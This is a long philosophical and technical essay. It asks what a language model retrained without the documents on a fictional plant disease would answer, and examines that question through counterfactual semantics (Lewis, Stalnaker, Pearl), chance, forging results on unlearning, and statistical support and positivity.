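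$w_1$ is closer than $w_4$ by the first criterion and closer than $w_2$ by the second. It is closer than $w_3$ by the third, because the extra miracle in $w_3$ produces only an approximate match, which the fourth criterion gives almost no weight.

This also rules out the freak copying fault, which needs a second miracle and produces only a model that resembles the existing one on Q1 but has different weights. More generally, a small change to the data can have large effects on the model, just as a small change in Nixon's brain can start a war, so the closest history need not end with the model most like the original.

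The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes a counterexample to the criteria from Sidney Morgenbesser. You decline to bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet, you would have won. That judgment holds the result of the toss fixed, even though the toss comes after the imagined history departs from the real one. The fourth criterion discounts this kind of similarity. Lewis knew of the case and admitted that he could not explain why some examples come out one way and some the other. A developer faces a similar choice about whether to hold the random numbers in a training run fixed.

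### What the criteria favour

History (d), in which nobody ever studied tarn blight, does badly on the second criterion. It has to depart from the actual world before the first researcher studied the disease, perhaps decades before training, while the other three can match the actual world until training is under way. Small differences also tend to grow over time. The researchers would have studied and written about something else, and after several decades the same company might not exist or might train a different model.

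One can still argue for (d) by what Lewis called backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed event to what must have happened earlier for it to occur. Suppose the developer collects every document on the web. On this argument, the 1,000 documents could be missing from the training set only if they were missing from the web, so nobody can have studied the disease. Lewis's example is Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could backtrack and conclude that if he did ask, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

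Lewis thought each conclusion can be right in a suitable conversation. But people ordinarily hold the past fixed and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Likewise, on the ordinary reading of the removal counterfactual, the documents are still on the web and the developer somehow failed to collect them.

People who find (d) attractive may instead be imagining a history like $w_4$, in which nobody knows anything about tarn blight but the other documents stay exactly as they are. The study of the disease left traces in seed catalogues, growers' letters and papers that compare it with its relatives. For all of these to lose every effect of the research and otherwise read as they do now, many unrelated things would have to go differently without any cause. Lewis argued that events typically leave many varied traces and that erasing different kinds takes different kinds of miracle, so the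 first criterion counts heavily against such a world.

Histories (a) and (b) need only a small, late change, such as an engineer mistakenly adding one folder to the list of files to skip. If the documents are in random order, the first of the 1,000 comes on average about 1,000 documents into the run. The imagined history can match the actual one exactly until shortly before that document, and the model's weights differ after it.

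(a) is slightly closer than (c), because of the second criterion. The first and third criteria do not separate them, since one slip can exclude 1,200 files as easily as 1,000. The training set in (a) is more like the actual one, but this is approximate similarity, which the fourth criterion discounts. On the second criterion, (c) has to depart from actual history earlier than (a) if the first of the 1,200 files in the random order is a passing mention, which happens in one order out of six. In the other five, the two histories can depart at the same moment, and (a) gains only a little extra exact match, for example in the stored copies of the 200 files.

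A simpler analysis in the same paper gives a clearer result. Lewis thought it too narrow for a general theory but accepted its results in ordinary cases about a particular time. It requires the imagined world to match the actual past until a short transition period, and then to differ no more than the supposition requires. The 1,000 documents can be left out without leaving out the 200 passing mentions, so (a) and (b) are closer to actual history than (c).

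A developer who considers tarn blight dangerous would also want to remove any seed catalogues that print the organism's name, as in (c), but (a) and (b) keep them. Lewis's criteria don't depend on the danger, and the fourth explicitly excludes such concerns.

The developer could reach (c) with the same ranking by changing the supposition from "if the model had not trained on the 1,000 documents" to "if no training document had mentioned tarn blight". Histories (a) and (b) no longer fit, (d) is still remote, and (c) is now among the closest. Choosing between example-level and topic-level removal then means choosing between two suppositions, each with its own closest worlds. This seems a better description than saying that safety and privacy researchers disagree about which world is closest.

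### Ties between shorter training and replacement text

As with Bizet and Verdi, Lewis's criteria give no clear reason to prefer (a) or (b). Both can begin with the same kind of slip at the same moment. (a) makes training 0.1% shorter but leaves the other training documents unchanged, while (b) keeps training the same length but adds 1,000 documents that the actual model never saw.

(b) also covers many histories, since the new documents could be about beekeeping or railways, or could be second copies of documents already in the set. Some replacements are clearly worse than others. Filling the gap with random characters would be a needless change, like the one in the worlds Lewis dismisses, where Nixon's missiles carry confetti.

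Suppose, to keep things simple, that there is one model of each kind. The model in (a) replies "I don't know" to Q1 and gives 30 °C for Q2, the temperature at which the disease stops growing. The model in (b) makes up a Latin name for Q1 and gives 29 °C for Q2. If the two histories tie and no others are as close, the two theories give these verdicts:

| Claim about the model without the documents | Lewis | Stalnaker |
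|---|---|---|
| It would have given a temperature between 28 and 32 °C | True | True |
| It would have given 30 °C | False | Indeterminate |
| It would have replied "I don't know" to Q1 | False | Indeterminate |
| Either it would have replied "I don't know" to Q1, or it would have replied something else | False | True |

The last row looks odd for Lewis, because the model gives some reply in each history. He accepts that it would have replied either "I don't know" or something else. But he denies that it would have replied "I don't know", and he also denies that it would have replied something else.

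Under both Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, someone grading an unlearned model can expect a temperature near 30 °C but has no basis for insisting on exactly 30, because a broad claim can be true when several imagined histories are equally close, even if an exact one is not. If the grader insists on "I don't know" for Q1, that is a false claim about what the model would have said according to Lewis, while according to Stalnaker it is neither true nor false until someone makes the ranking of histories more precise, for instance by requiring training to be equally long.

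The usual definition of the retrained model already rules out the replacement text in (b), because the model is trained on the retain set alone. This convention is reasonable, but it is hard to see what fact about similarity would make it the correct one.

Histories (a) and (b) may not even be tied. *Ordering Semantics* compares Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories with John Pollock's, which also allows two worlds to be incomparable, meaning that neither is closer and they are not equally close. This fits (a) and (b) quite well, since nobody knows how to weigh 0.1% of training time against 1,000 unfamiliar documents. It still would not support the exact claims, because neither history would be closer than the other.

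Histories that differ in why the data was removed can also tie for closest. Lewis needed his transition period because something has to lead up to a change. A match a foot from the striking surface has to move before anyone can strike it. The tarn blight documents also have to go missing for some reason, such as an engineer's mistake, a licensing dispute or a decision that the topic is dangerous. Lewis expected that there would often be no fact about which transition would have happened.

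The choice of history can affect a language model's answer. A developer who left the documents out because they were dangerous might also train the model to refuse questions about tarn blight, while one who lost them by accident would not. If both histories are equally close, the model would refuse Q1 in one and perhaps guess in the other, even though the pretraining data are identical. Anyone who wants a definite answer has to specify the post-training examples as well as the documents.

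### Whether a purpose can choose the history

Lewis and Stalnaker would accept that different people want different histories. Lewis gave the example of Julius Caesar commanding in the Korean War. He thought it could be right to say that Caesar would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on the conversation, but not both at once. Stalnaker compared the selection function to the range of a word like "all". The word keeps one meaning, but the setting determines whether it covers everyone in a room or everyone in the world.

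On this view, each of the four histories can be right for somebody. A person who has asked a developer to erase certain records may care about (a), and a researcher who wants to compare models after equal amounts of training may prefer (b). A safety team may need (c), and a historian who wonders how plant science would have developed without the disease would want (d). It would be a mistake to mix them, for example by training a comparison model as in (a) and expecting it to be as ignorant as the model in (c).

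Critics of similarity orderings think the drawbacks of this flexibility outweigh its benefits. According to the encyclopedia, G. Lee Bowie complained that nobody can justify a system of weights like Lewis's without circular reasoning, because the weights have to be so complicated to give the right verdicts. Angelika Kratzer objected that the theory stays "vague where our intuitions are relatively sharp", and Alan Hájek objected that Lewis's ordering has no basis in science.

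Nelson Goodman ran into this circularity in 1947, before the theory existed. He considered the claim that a match would have lit if someone had struck it. To evaluate the claim, we have to assume that there was oxygen in the room and that the match was dry, but we can't assume that the room stayed dark. Goodman could only specify the facts to keep as those that would still have held if someone had struck the match, which is another counterfactual.

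Lewis's method is openly circular in a similar way, since he uses known counterfactuals to work out the ranking. The circularity is harmless in the Nixon case, where everyone agrees on the verdict and the ranking only has to explain it. But for Q1, nobody knows in advance what the model would have said about the organism, so there is no agreed verdict to test a ranking against. A safety team that wants (c) can adopt a ranking that puts (c) first and then report that (c) is the closest history, but the report adds nothing to the team's original choice.

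Stalnaker has an answer to part of this complaint. He imagines wondering what would have happened if he had asked his boss for a raise yesterday. He chooses which world he is wondering about, one with the same boss, habits and history up to yesterday, but he does not choose how the boss responds. He can look for evidence of that by asking the secretary what mood the boss was in, or by watching how the boss treats a similar request from someone else.

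The answer works for (c). A team that picks (c) has decided what the model trains on but still has to find out how the model answers. It could train the model and test it, or train a smaller one on similarly filtered data and treat the result as evidence. The team might not like the result, since such a model would probably still get Q2 right.

So the critics are right that similarity doesn't determine which history to use, and the developer has to choose one and should say which. But the critics would be wrong to conclude that this makes the counterfactual empty, as long as the developer's choice concerns the data and the training and leaves open how the model would answer. This defence fails if the developer picks whichever history ends with the model refusing Q1. No experiment could then show that the model would have answered differently, because the developer would switch to another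 history.

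## Removing data as an intervention on a training run

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed an account of counterfactuals that starts from a model of what causes what, rather than from a ranking of possible worlds. To find out what would have happened, one changes a single variable in the model directly and works out the consequences.

Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, explains interventions with a forest fire. The variable $FF$ is 1 if there is a fire, $L$ is 1 if lightning strikes, and $MD$ is 1 if an arsonist drops a match. If either cause is enough, then $FF = \max(L, MD)$. To ask about the same day without lightning, one intervenes by replacing whatever normally determines $L$ with $L = 0$. The other equations stay the same, and background conditions, such as whatever determines whether the arsonist drops a match, keep their actual values. There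 is then a fire only if the arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both causes, the equation is $FF = \min(L, MD)$, and setting $L = 0$ prevents the fire.

### Training as a causal model

A training run fits this form well:

$$W = T(D, H, S), \qquad Y = g(W, q).$$

$D$ is the set of training documents and $H$ is everything else the developer decides, including the length of training and the post-training examples. $S$ is the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all the random numbers in the run. The training procedure $T$ turns $D$, $H$ and $S$ into weights $W$, and the model with those weights gives answer $Y = g(W, q)$ to query $q$. For simplicity, we assume that the model always gives its most probable reply. Removing the tarn blight documents means setting $D$ to the retain set $R$, so the answer is $g(T(R, H, S), q)$.

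The account suits training better than most historical events. Nobody has equations for how a nuclear war starts, but a developer has $T$ as code, along with the files and the seed, and can run it again. The question has an answer even if the run is too expensive to do, just as a long column of figures has a total before anyone adds it up.

The account also deals with Goodman's problem of which facts to keep. It keeps whatever does not depend on the changed variable and recalculates the rest. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes Pearl's claim that counterfactuals "rest directly on the mechanisms" that produce the imagined worlds, without needing an abstract notion of similarity. The account easily explains Morgenbesser's bet, which Lewis could not explain. How the coin lands does not depend on whether you bet, so if you had bet on heads, it would still have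 landed heads and you would have won. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by Dorothy Edgington, who keeps later facts fixed if they are causally independent of the supposition.

The developer still has to choose which variable to change, but a causal model makes that choice explicit. The variable could be the list of training files, as in histories (a) to (c), or whether anyone ever studied the disease, as in (d).

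### How far the two accounts disagree

Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that, for causal models without feedback, the causal-model account places no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's theory. A model has no feedback if its variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. A training run meets this condition because the documents affect the weights and the weights affect the answers, never the reverse. Halpern found mistakes in the argument but confirmed a version of the claim, showing that causal models without feedback correspond exactly to one class of possible-worlds structures. The correspondence does not hold for a slightly wider class of models, which can have feedback but still have only one solution.

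*A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) credits Zhang with showing how to build Stalnaker's selection function out of interventions. In this construction, the closest world is the solution of the altered equations. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) likens an intervention to Lewis's small miracle, which also separates an event from its normal causes. So for a training run, the interventionist and closest-world accounts can agree on every counterfactual, though they differ over where the ranking of worlds comes from.

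Causal models do not easily handle "if" clauses containing "or", because a clause such as "if the developer had deleted the documents or replaced them" does not give $D$ a single value. *Interventionist counterfactuals* (Briggs, 2012) extends the method by requiring the "then" part to hold under every intervention that makes the "if" part true. For deletion or replacement, this gives the same verdicts on Q2 as Lewis's theory does when the two histories tie. For a simple intervention, which produces exactly one altered model, Stalnaker's excluded middle holds.

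Under this extension, modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B", fails for some counterfactuals that contain other counterfactuals. Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse questions about tarn blight if and only if the company's lawyers flag the topic. They have not flagged it, so there is no refusal training and the model answers. The counterfactual "if there were no refusal training, then if the lawyers flagged the topic, the model would answer" is true, because the first intervention cuts the link between the lawyers and the refusal training. Since there is in fact no refusal training, modus ponens would lead to "if the lawyers flagged the topic, the model would answer". But that is false, because without the intervention the link is still in place and a flag would lead to refusal training. Holding something at its actual value can therefore change which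 counterfactuals are true, which matters when a developer decides whether to hold post-training fixed.

### What "everything else the same" means

The equations keep the seed as it was, but this achieves less than it seems to. Developers train on small batches of documents and adjust the weights after each batch. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the documents. With 100 documents per batch, the original run has 10,000 batches. At least three runs without the 1,000 documents could claim to use the same seed:

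- The computer shuffles the remaining 999,000 documents with the old seed. Because the list is shorter, this will usually give an unrelated order.
- The developer keeps the old order and closes the gaps. Each deletion moves all later documents up one place, so by the end they arrive ten batches early.
- The developer keeps the old order and leaves the gaps. Every document stays in its old batch, but about 950 batches are now slightly smaller, and each document left in them has slightly more influence.

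Developers also usually reduce the size of the adjustments on a schedule planned for the whole run. If closing the gaps leaves 9,990 batches, they must either stop ten batches early or compress the schedule.

The order of the training data can matter a great deal. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes work by Shumailov and colleagues in which the order alone could slow training, stop it, or teach a model behaviour that its data did not contain. An attacker chose those orders, and a random reshuffle presumably has less effect. Thudi and colleagues also point out that different hardware rounds numbers differently. These small errors accumulate, so two runs that start with the same weights can end with very different ones.

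Epidemiologists call this kind of problem "multiple versions of treatment", and Tyler VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán have analysed it. Studies of cause and effect usually assume consistency, meaning that the observed outcome of a person who received a treatment is the one they would have had under that treatment. This assumption only makes sense if the treatment is specific enough. Some people lose ten kilograms by exercising and others because they are ill, so there may be no single answer to how long someone would live if they were ten kilograms lighter. One remedy is to describe the treatment in more detail, until the remaining versions all have the same outcome. Another is to state how common each version is and average over them.

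The phrase "trained without the 1,000 documents" is specific enough for Q3, because every version leaves thousands of documents about how fungal diseases spread. On Q1, the three versions might give three different replies, so a developer who ran one of them would learn only what that version does.

The developer's own reactions could make a bigger difference. Suppose the company adds farming text to the training data whenever the model's score on a farming test drops, and removing the 1,000 documents makes it drop. If the causal model includes this reaction, the intervention also leads to extra farming text, and the result is the model the company would have released. If the developer holds everything else at its actual value, the result is the model the same training procedure would have produced without the documents. The usual definition of the retrained model holds everything else fixed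 in this way. The argument that the answer already exists works well only for that definition, because the developer has code for the training procedure but nobody has an equation for how engineers react to a low score.

### One seed or many

Suppose the developer reshuffles the remaining documents, and the original run used seed 17. Pearl's account keeps background conditions at their actual values, so the answer is the one given by a model trained on the retain set with seed 17. In the betting example, holding the toss fixed made sense because it was the same toss whether or not you bet. But with documents removed, seed 17 produces an order unrelated to the original one. Apart from the starting weights, the new run resembles the original no more than a run with seed 18 would. Pearl's account therefore gives a definite answer, but there is little reason to prefer it to the answer from another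 seed.

It is more useful to know how often each answer comes up across seeds:

$$\Pr(Y = y \mid \mathrm{do}(D = R)) = \sum_s \Pr(S = s)\,\mathbf{1}[g(T(R, H, s), q) = y].$$

Here "do" marks an intervention, and $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If 40 out of 100 equally likely seeds lead to "I don't know" on Q1, 35 to an invented Latin name and 25 to the name of a relative, the probabilities of these answers are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

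Triantafillou and colleagues note that different seeds produce slightly different weights, but the answers may differ by more than that suggests. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues reported on image, medical and language models that differed only in their random seed. The models did about equally well on ordinary test data but varied much more on inputs unlike their training data. The problem is still open. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that runs with identical architectures can end in qualitatively different solutions, with some memorizing and others generalizing. It adds that infinitely many functions can fit the same training data and differ elsewhere, so the model's behaviour elsewhere depends on inductive bias, which is whatever in the training procedure favours one such function over another. Yang and Yeung's repeated retraining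 runs also produced different answers about individual facts. Different seeds should agree on Q3, nearly agree on Q2 and disagree on Q1.

### Whether chance makes "would" false

The first example in Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* is a coin that nobody will ever toss. Hájek argues that "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false, because there is no particular way that a chance process would turn out. Hájek's slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". The argument applies even if the chance of tails is only one in a million. Since quantum mechanics gives almost any event some tiny chance of not happening, Hájek concludes that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down".

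Hájek argues that a high chance of an outcome, however high, is not enough to make it true that the outcome would happen. Suppose a coin whose chance of heads is 0.999999 were tossed 100 million times. If a high enough chance were sufficient for "would", each toss would land heads, so all of them would. But the chance of that is about $3.7 \times 10^{-44}$, so the same assumption also implies that they would not all land heads.

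The same thing happens with benchmarks. Suppose a retrained model has a 99% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions about fungi correctly, independently of the others. If a 99% chance were enough to say that the model would answer a question correctly, we could say so for every question and conclude that it would get a perfect score. But the chance of a perfect score is about 0.00004, and the expected number of mistakes is ten.

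A computer generates its "random" numbers from a seed by a fixed rule, so a seed is not quite like a coin. Specifying the seed, the version of the removal and the hardware leaves almost nothing to chance, but "if the model had not trained on the documents" specifies none of these. Hájek also argues that imprecision can make counterfactuals false. This argument fits training better than the one from chance, because the supposition covers many runs that end in different answers and does not specify which run is meant.

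In *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, Kocurek thinks such counterfactuals are unsettled, not false. On Kocurek's reconstruction, Hájek's argument needs two principles: if a tossed coin would have some chance of landing tails, then it could land tails, and if it could land tails, then it is not true that it would land heads. Kocurek shows that these principles, together with a few other plausible ones, imply the absurd conclusion that a tossed coin could not have both some chance of heads and some chance of tails. Kocurek compares counterfactuals to claims about the future. Before a toss, "the coin will land heads" is unsettled, but that does not make it false.

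The dispute matters little for unlearning, because both philosophers allow counterfactuals about chances. According to Kocurek, Hájek uses them to explain why people find ordinary counterfactuals useful even though most are false. Similarly, it can be true that a model trained without the documents would have a 40% chance of replying "I don't know" to Q1. A developer who states the claim this way avoids the dispute, but has to specify which seeds and versions the 40% covers.

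### Reaching the same weights without the data

A probability over training runs is a property of the training procedure, and Thudi and colleagues argue that unlearning, too, makes sense only as a property of the procedure. Their argument begins with a single training step, in which the computer works out how each document in a batch would change the weights and then applies the average change. Two documents that would move a weight by 3 units and 1 unit have the same effect on it as two that would move it by 2.5 and 1.5, because both pairs average 2. So a batch that contains an unwanted document may have a substitute that doesn't contain it but changes the weights in the same way. If every such batch has a substitute, a run that never uses the document can end with the same weights. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

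In practice, the substitute batch at each step only has to match the original batch's effect to within a small error. Let $\sigma^2$ measure how much the changes from single documents vary, and let $b$ be the number of documents in a batch. The probability that a random batch's average change differs from the overall average by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $\sigma^2 / (b\varepsilon^2)$. Doubling the batch size halves this bound, so large batches tend to have similar effects and can replace one another. In tests on a small network that reads handwritten digits, substitute batches of 1,000 images reproduced the original step with an error of about 0.000001, before hardware noise.

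If forging is possible, training with or without the document can produce the same weights, so nobody can tell which happened by inspecting them. This undermines any definition that counts a model as unlearned if training without the data could have produced it, because the original model might already qualify without the developer doing anything. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can only claim to have used a particular unlearning algorithm, and should let outsiders check that claim.

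Forging may be hard to hide. In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove for several kinds of model that suitable substitutes make up a vanishingly small share of all possible data. A forger would need unusual examples, which an auditor might notice. But even without fraud, definitions based on weights alone fail when the training set contains duplicates. If it contains two identical copies of a page and someone asks the developer to remove one, the other is a perfect substitute. Thudi and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who lend identical Lego bricks for a castle, one of whom wants theirs back.

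Their result is less convincing when the data removed covers a whole topic. The proof assumes that the original and substitute data are random samples from the same source, but a retain set with no documents about tarn blight differs systematically from the forget set. A batch from which the model learns the name *Morvella pallida* may have no close substitute among documents that never mention it.

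Even where forging works, it shows only that a run without the documents could have ended with the original weights. Someone has to pick the substitute batches for that purpose, and a random shuffle would almost never produce them. The original model's answer to Q1 is therefore poor evidence of what a retrained model would answer. Comparing distributions of models does not fully solve the problem. Thudi and colleagues point out that a forger can also choose how often each batch comes up and so reproduce the original distribution. To prevent this, the developer has to fix the rule for ordering the documents before asking how the model would have answered.

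## Support, positivity and what data cannot settle

If the causal model of training is right, a developer can find out how a model trained without the tarn blight documents would answer Q1 by running the training code on the remaining documents. But if none of those documents names the organism, nothing in the training data bears on the answer, and it can seem that no answer could be right. Statisticians and epidemiologists often face questions about cases their data do not cover, and we can use their concepts to judge how much of this worry is justified.

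### Support and identification

Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, considers predicting a variable $y$ from another variable $x$. The support of $x$ is the set of values near which observations can turn up:

$$\mathrm{supp}(x) = \{x_0 : \Pr(\|x - x_0\| < d) > 0 \text{ for every distance } d > 0\}.$$

If an earnings survey samples only people aged 18 to 65, age 40 is in the support and age 80 is outside it.

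Manski separates two limits on what researchers can learn. Statistical inference concerns what they can conclude from a finite sample, while identification concerns what they could conclude from an unlimited one, given their assumptions. Surveying the earnings of more people aged 18 to 65 makes the estimate for 40-year-olds more precise but adds nothing about 80-year-olds, because the relationship between age and earnings among the people surveyed would be the same whatever 80-year-olds earned.

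To draw any conclusion about earnings at age 80, researchers need an assumption about the whole age range, such as that earnings follow a straight line. Assuming only that earnings change smoothly with age is not enough. It implies that people just over 65 earn close to what 65-year-olds earn, but it doesn't specify whether 80 counts as close to 65. If an assumption is wrong within the support, the data can show it. Off the support, where Manski calls failure "inherently not detectable", researchers can only judge which assumption is more plausible or collect data on 80-year-olds.

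### Positivity

Positivity is a similar condition for comparing treatments. Let $A$ be the treatment a person receives and $Z$ the characteristics that researchers need to adjust for, such as age and severity of illness. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, distinguish two versions. Deterministic positivity requires that

$$\Pr(A = a \mid Z = z) \ge \epsilon > 0$$

for each treatment $a$ being compared and every combination of characteristics $z$ that occurs in the population. Stochastic positivity requires that, in the sample researchers actually have, at least one person with each observed combination received each treatment.

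According to *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. If doctors follow the guidelines, even a very large registry will contain no late arrivals who received the drug, which makes this a deterministic violation. If the guidelines allowed the drug but none of the 30 late arrivals in a small registry happened to get it, the violation would be stochastic, and a larger registry might remove it. In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. Zivich and colleagues note that patients with a penicillin allergy occasionally get penicillin by mistake, so their chance of treatment is not quite zero.

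They also give an invented sample of 246 people, whom they sort by two yes-or-no characteristics, $V$ and $W$:

| Group | Treated people with the outcome | Untreated people with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $V=1, W=1$ | 7 of 17 | 18 of 50 |
| $V=1, W=0$ | 9 of 38 | 11 of 26 |
| $V=0, W=1$ | 15 of 75 | 11 of 25 |
| $V=0, W=0$ | 7 of 15 | 0 of 0 |

To estimate how common the outcome would be if nobody received treatment, one would average the rates among untreated people in each group, weighted by group size. The last group has no untreated people, so its rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Whether this positivity violation is deterministic or stochastic depends on why everyone in that group was treated, which the table does not show.

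If the gap is due to chance, a statistical model can fill it using data from the other groups, but the result then depends on the model. Zivich and colleagues describe estimating each person's chance of treatment with a random forest, a flexible method that sorts people into small groups. With at least ten people per group, the estimates are close to those of a simple regression. With a minimum of five, the method can again divide by zero. When the malware detector was missing a feature, its answer likewise depended on a constant that the programmer chose.

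Some writers go further and say that without positivity the effect does not exist. *Fragility in Average Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2025) sets out to prove that data do not identify the effect of a treatment on the people who received it unless comparable untreated people exist, then calls the effect "undefined" where they do not. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* uses the same word for the effect of a hysterectomy on people born without a uterus. That may be correct, since no operation on them would count as a hysterectomy. But a doctor could ignore the guidelines and give a late stroke patient the drug, and the patient would recover or not. The undefined quantity is the average outcome among late patients who received the drug, because there are none.

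### An argument that the question has no answer

One can make the same move about unlearning. Liu's suggestion that the counterfactual may be undefined comes close to it. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. With every document that names the organism gone, Q1 is off the support of the retain set.
2. If a query is off the support, the retain set does not fix its answer.
3. If the retain set does not fix the answer to a query, there is no fact about what a model trained on the retain set would answer.
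4. So there is no fact about what the retrained model would answer to Q1.

The first premise depends on how we describe queries, as discussed below, but it is reasonable for an arbitrary name. The second is Manski's point about 80-year-olds. A much simpler learning problem shows that the third is false.

Suppose the retained data give $y = x$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1, and the query is the value of $y$ at $x = 3$. One learner fits a straight line and answers 3. A nearest-neighbour learner copies the $y$ of the closest data point, $x = 1$, and answers 1. Both fit the data perfectly and give a definite answer, but the data give no reason to prefer either. The problem is identification, not sample size, because the data already include every point between 0 and 1.

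The retain set alone therefore does not determine the answer, but there is still a fact about what each learner would say, which the data and the learner's inductive bias together determine. In its research agenda on learning theory, UK AISI lists several sources of such bias in AI models, including the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the order of the training material and how the model splits text into tokens.

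Neural networks have inductive biases too, though theirs are harder to predict. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) finds that the predictions of simple ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the range of their training data, so such a network would probably answer about 3. ReLUs are units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports instead that as inputs get further from the training data, predictions often drift towards the best single prediction that could be made without the input. For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, with squared error as the penalty, that prediction is 0.5.

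Knowing the architecture may not be enough to predict the answer. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a measurement in which a network of GELUs diverged in both directions, even though a single GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU, grows steadily in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

The further a query is from the data, the more two learners can disagree. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), prove this for learners whose slopes have a limit. If learners $g_1$ and $g_2$ agree at a point $x^*$ and their slopes never exceed $L_1$ and $L_2$, then

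$$|g_1(x) - g_2(x)| \le (L_1 + L_2)\,|x - x^*|.$$

The straight line and nearest neighbour agree at $x^* = 1$, and neither is ever steeper than 1. At $x = 1.1$ they can differ by at most 0.2, and they actually differ by 0.1. At $x = 3$ the limit is 4 and they differ by 2. The formula gives only a maximum, so learners with similar biases may still agree far from the data.

### The same gap in learning grammar

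Linguists have long argued about a similar gap. According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, children hear too little to rule out every wrong rule of grammar, yet they reliably settle on the right one, so they must be born with biases specific to language. This argument also assumes that the data leave the answer open, but its defenders conclude that something in the child settles it, not that there is no fact about how the child will speak. Their opponents reply that the data are richer than they seem, or that general ways of learning are enough.

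Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, tested this on language models. They built training sets of 10 to 50 million words resembling what children hear and read, and removed the sentences that directly show the correct rule for several kinds of grammar. They then trained three types of learner: transformers, the design behind current chatbots; LSTMs, an older type of neural network; and 5-gram models, which predict each word mainly from the four before it. The test was whether a learner found a correct sentence more probable than an incorrect one. For example, "The boy said the girl likes herself" should beat the same sentence ending in "himself". Guessing would score 50%. With 50 million words, the scores were:

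| Grammar tested | Transformer | LSTM | 5-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which noun "herself" refers to | 65.1% | 55.4% | 43.1% |
| Forming yes-or-no questions | 53.8% | 45.8% | 56.9% |
| Which parts of a sentence a question can ask about | 72.2% | 82.9% | 61.4% |
| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 84.9% | 63.6% | 74.6% |

Learners trained on the same text gave different answers, and none was best at everything. On "herself", transformers and 5-gram models differed by 22 points. When Yang and colleagues put the direct evidence back, the transformers' score fell by only 3 points. So on this test, the choice of learner mattered more than removing the direct evidence. The comparison is less clean than the one with straight lines, because related sentences stayed in the training sets and the learners may have differed in how well they used them.

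Part of the argument against the removal counterfactual still holds. Without a specified training procedure, the retain set may not determine what "a model" would say about tarn blight. The unlearning definitions avoid this problem by specifying the procedure $A$ that the retrained model must share with the original.

### Missing runs and missing coverage

Positivity can fail in two ways when a developer removes data, depending on whether the unit is a training run or a query.

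If the unit is a training run, the two treatments are training with the 1,000 documents and training without them. The developer has seen one run with the documents and none without, so positivity fails in the observed data. But only cost prevents the developer from doing a run without them. One such run gives one answer, and several show how often each answer comes up. The developer can start both runs from the same weights, whereas a doctor cannot treat a patient, record the outcome and then start over without the treatment.

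Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, filled this gap for small language models. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained new ones from the same starting weights after filtering out sentences with a particular feature. One test measured whether models preferred questions with the correct word order, such as "Which girls ran?" over "Which ran girls?". The largest model's accuracy fell from 58.7% to 44.5% when it trained without the relevant sentences. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the retrained model preferred the wrong sentence more often than the right one.

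When retraining a model without the data is too expensive, researchers sometimes estimate the result with influence functions, the method that Sindlinger and colleagues were testing. An influence function calculates how the trained weights would shift if one training example counted very slightly less, and how that shift would affect the model's output. Predicting the effect of removing the example completely requires extrapolating in a straight line from that small change. The calculation also assumes that training reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens with neural networks. Even an exact calculation for single examples can miss the combined effect of a group, as the memorization score did for the organism's name.

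The gap is different when the thing being studied is a query, because the retain set contains nothing that gives the organism's name, and retraining adds no data. Suppose the developer retrains 100 times and every model names the same relative of *Morvella pallida*. The developer can be confident about how retrained models answer Q1, but has no new evidence about what causes tarn blight. The agreement shows only that the training procedure has a strong inductive bias towards that name. In the same way, refitting the straight line 100 times would give 3 every time without making 3 more likely to be true.

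The argument against the removal counterfactual confuses these two gaps. Its first two premises are about what the retain set covers, but its conclusion is about a training run that nobody has observed. When the retain set doesn't cover a topic, it is wrong to treat the retrained model's answer as what the remaining documents support. The model would still give an answer, though, and the lack of coverage doesn't prevent a developer from finding out what it is.

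### What support means for text

The number 3 is clearly outside the range from 0 to 1, but it is less clear what counts as outside for text. The simplest test is whether the exact query appears in the retain set, but almost every long query is new. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, so a slightly unusual wording of Q3 will probably appear nowhere in the 998,800 documents left after topic-level removal. By this test, Q3 is off the support even though thousands of documents answer it.

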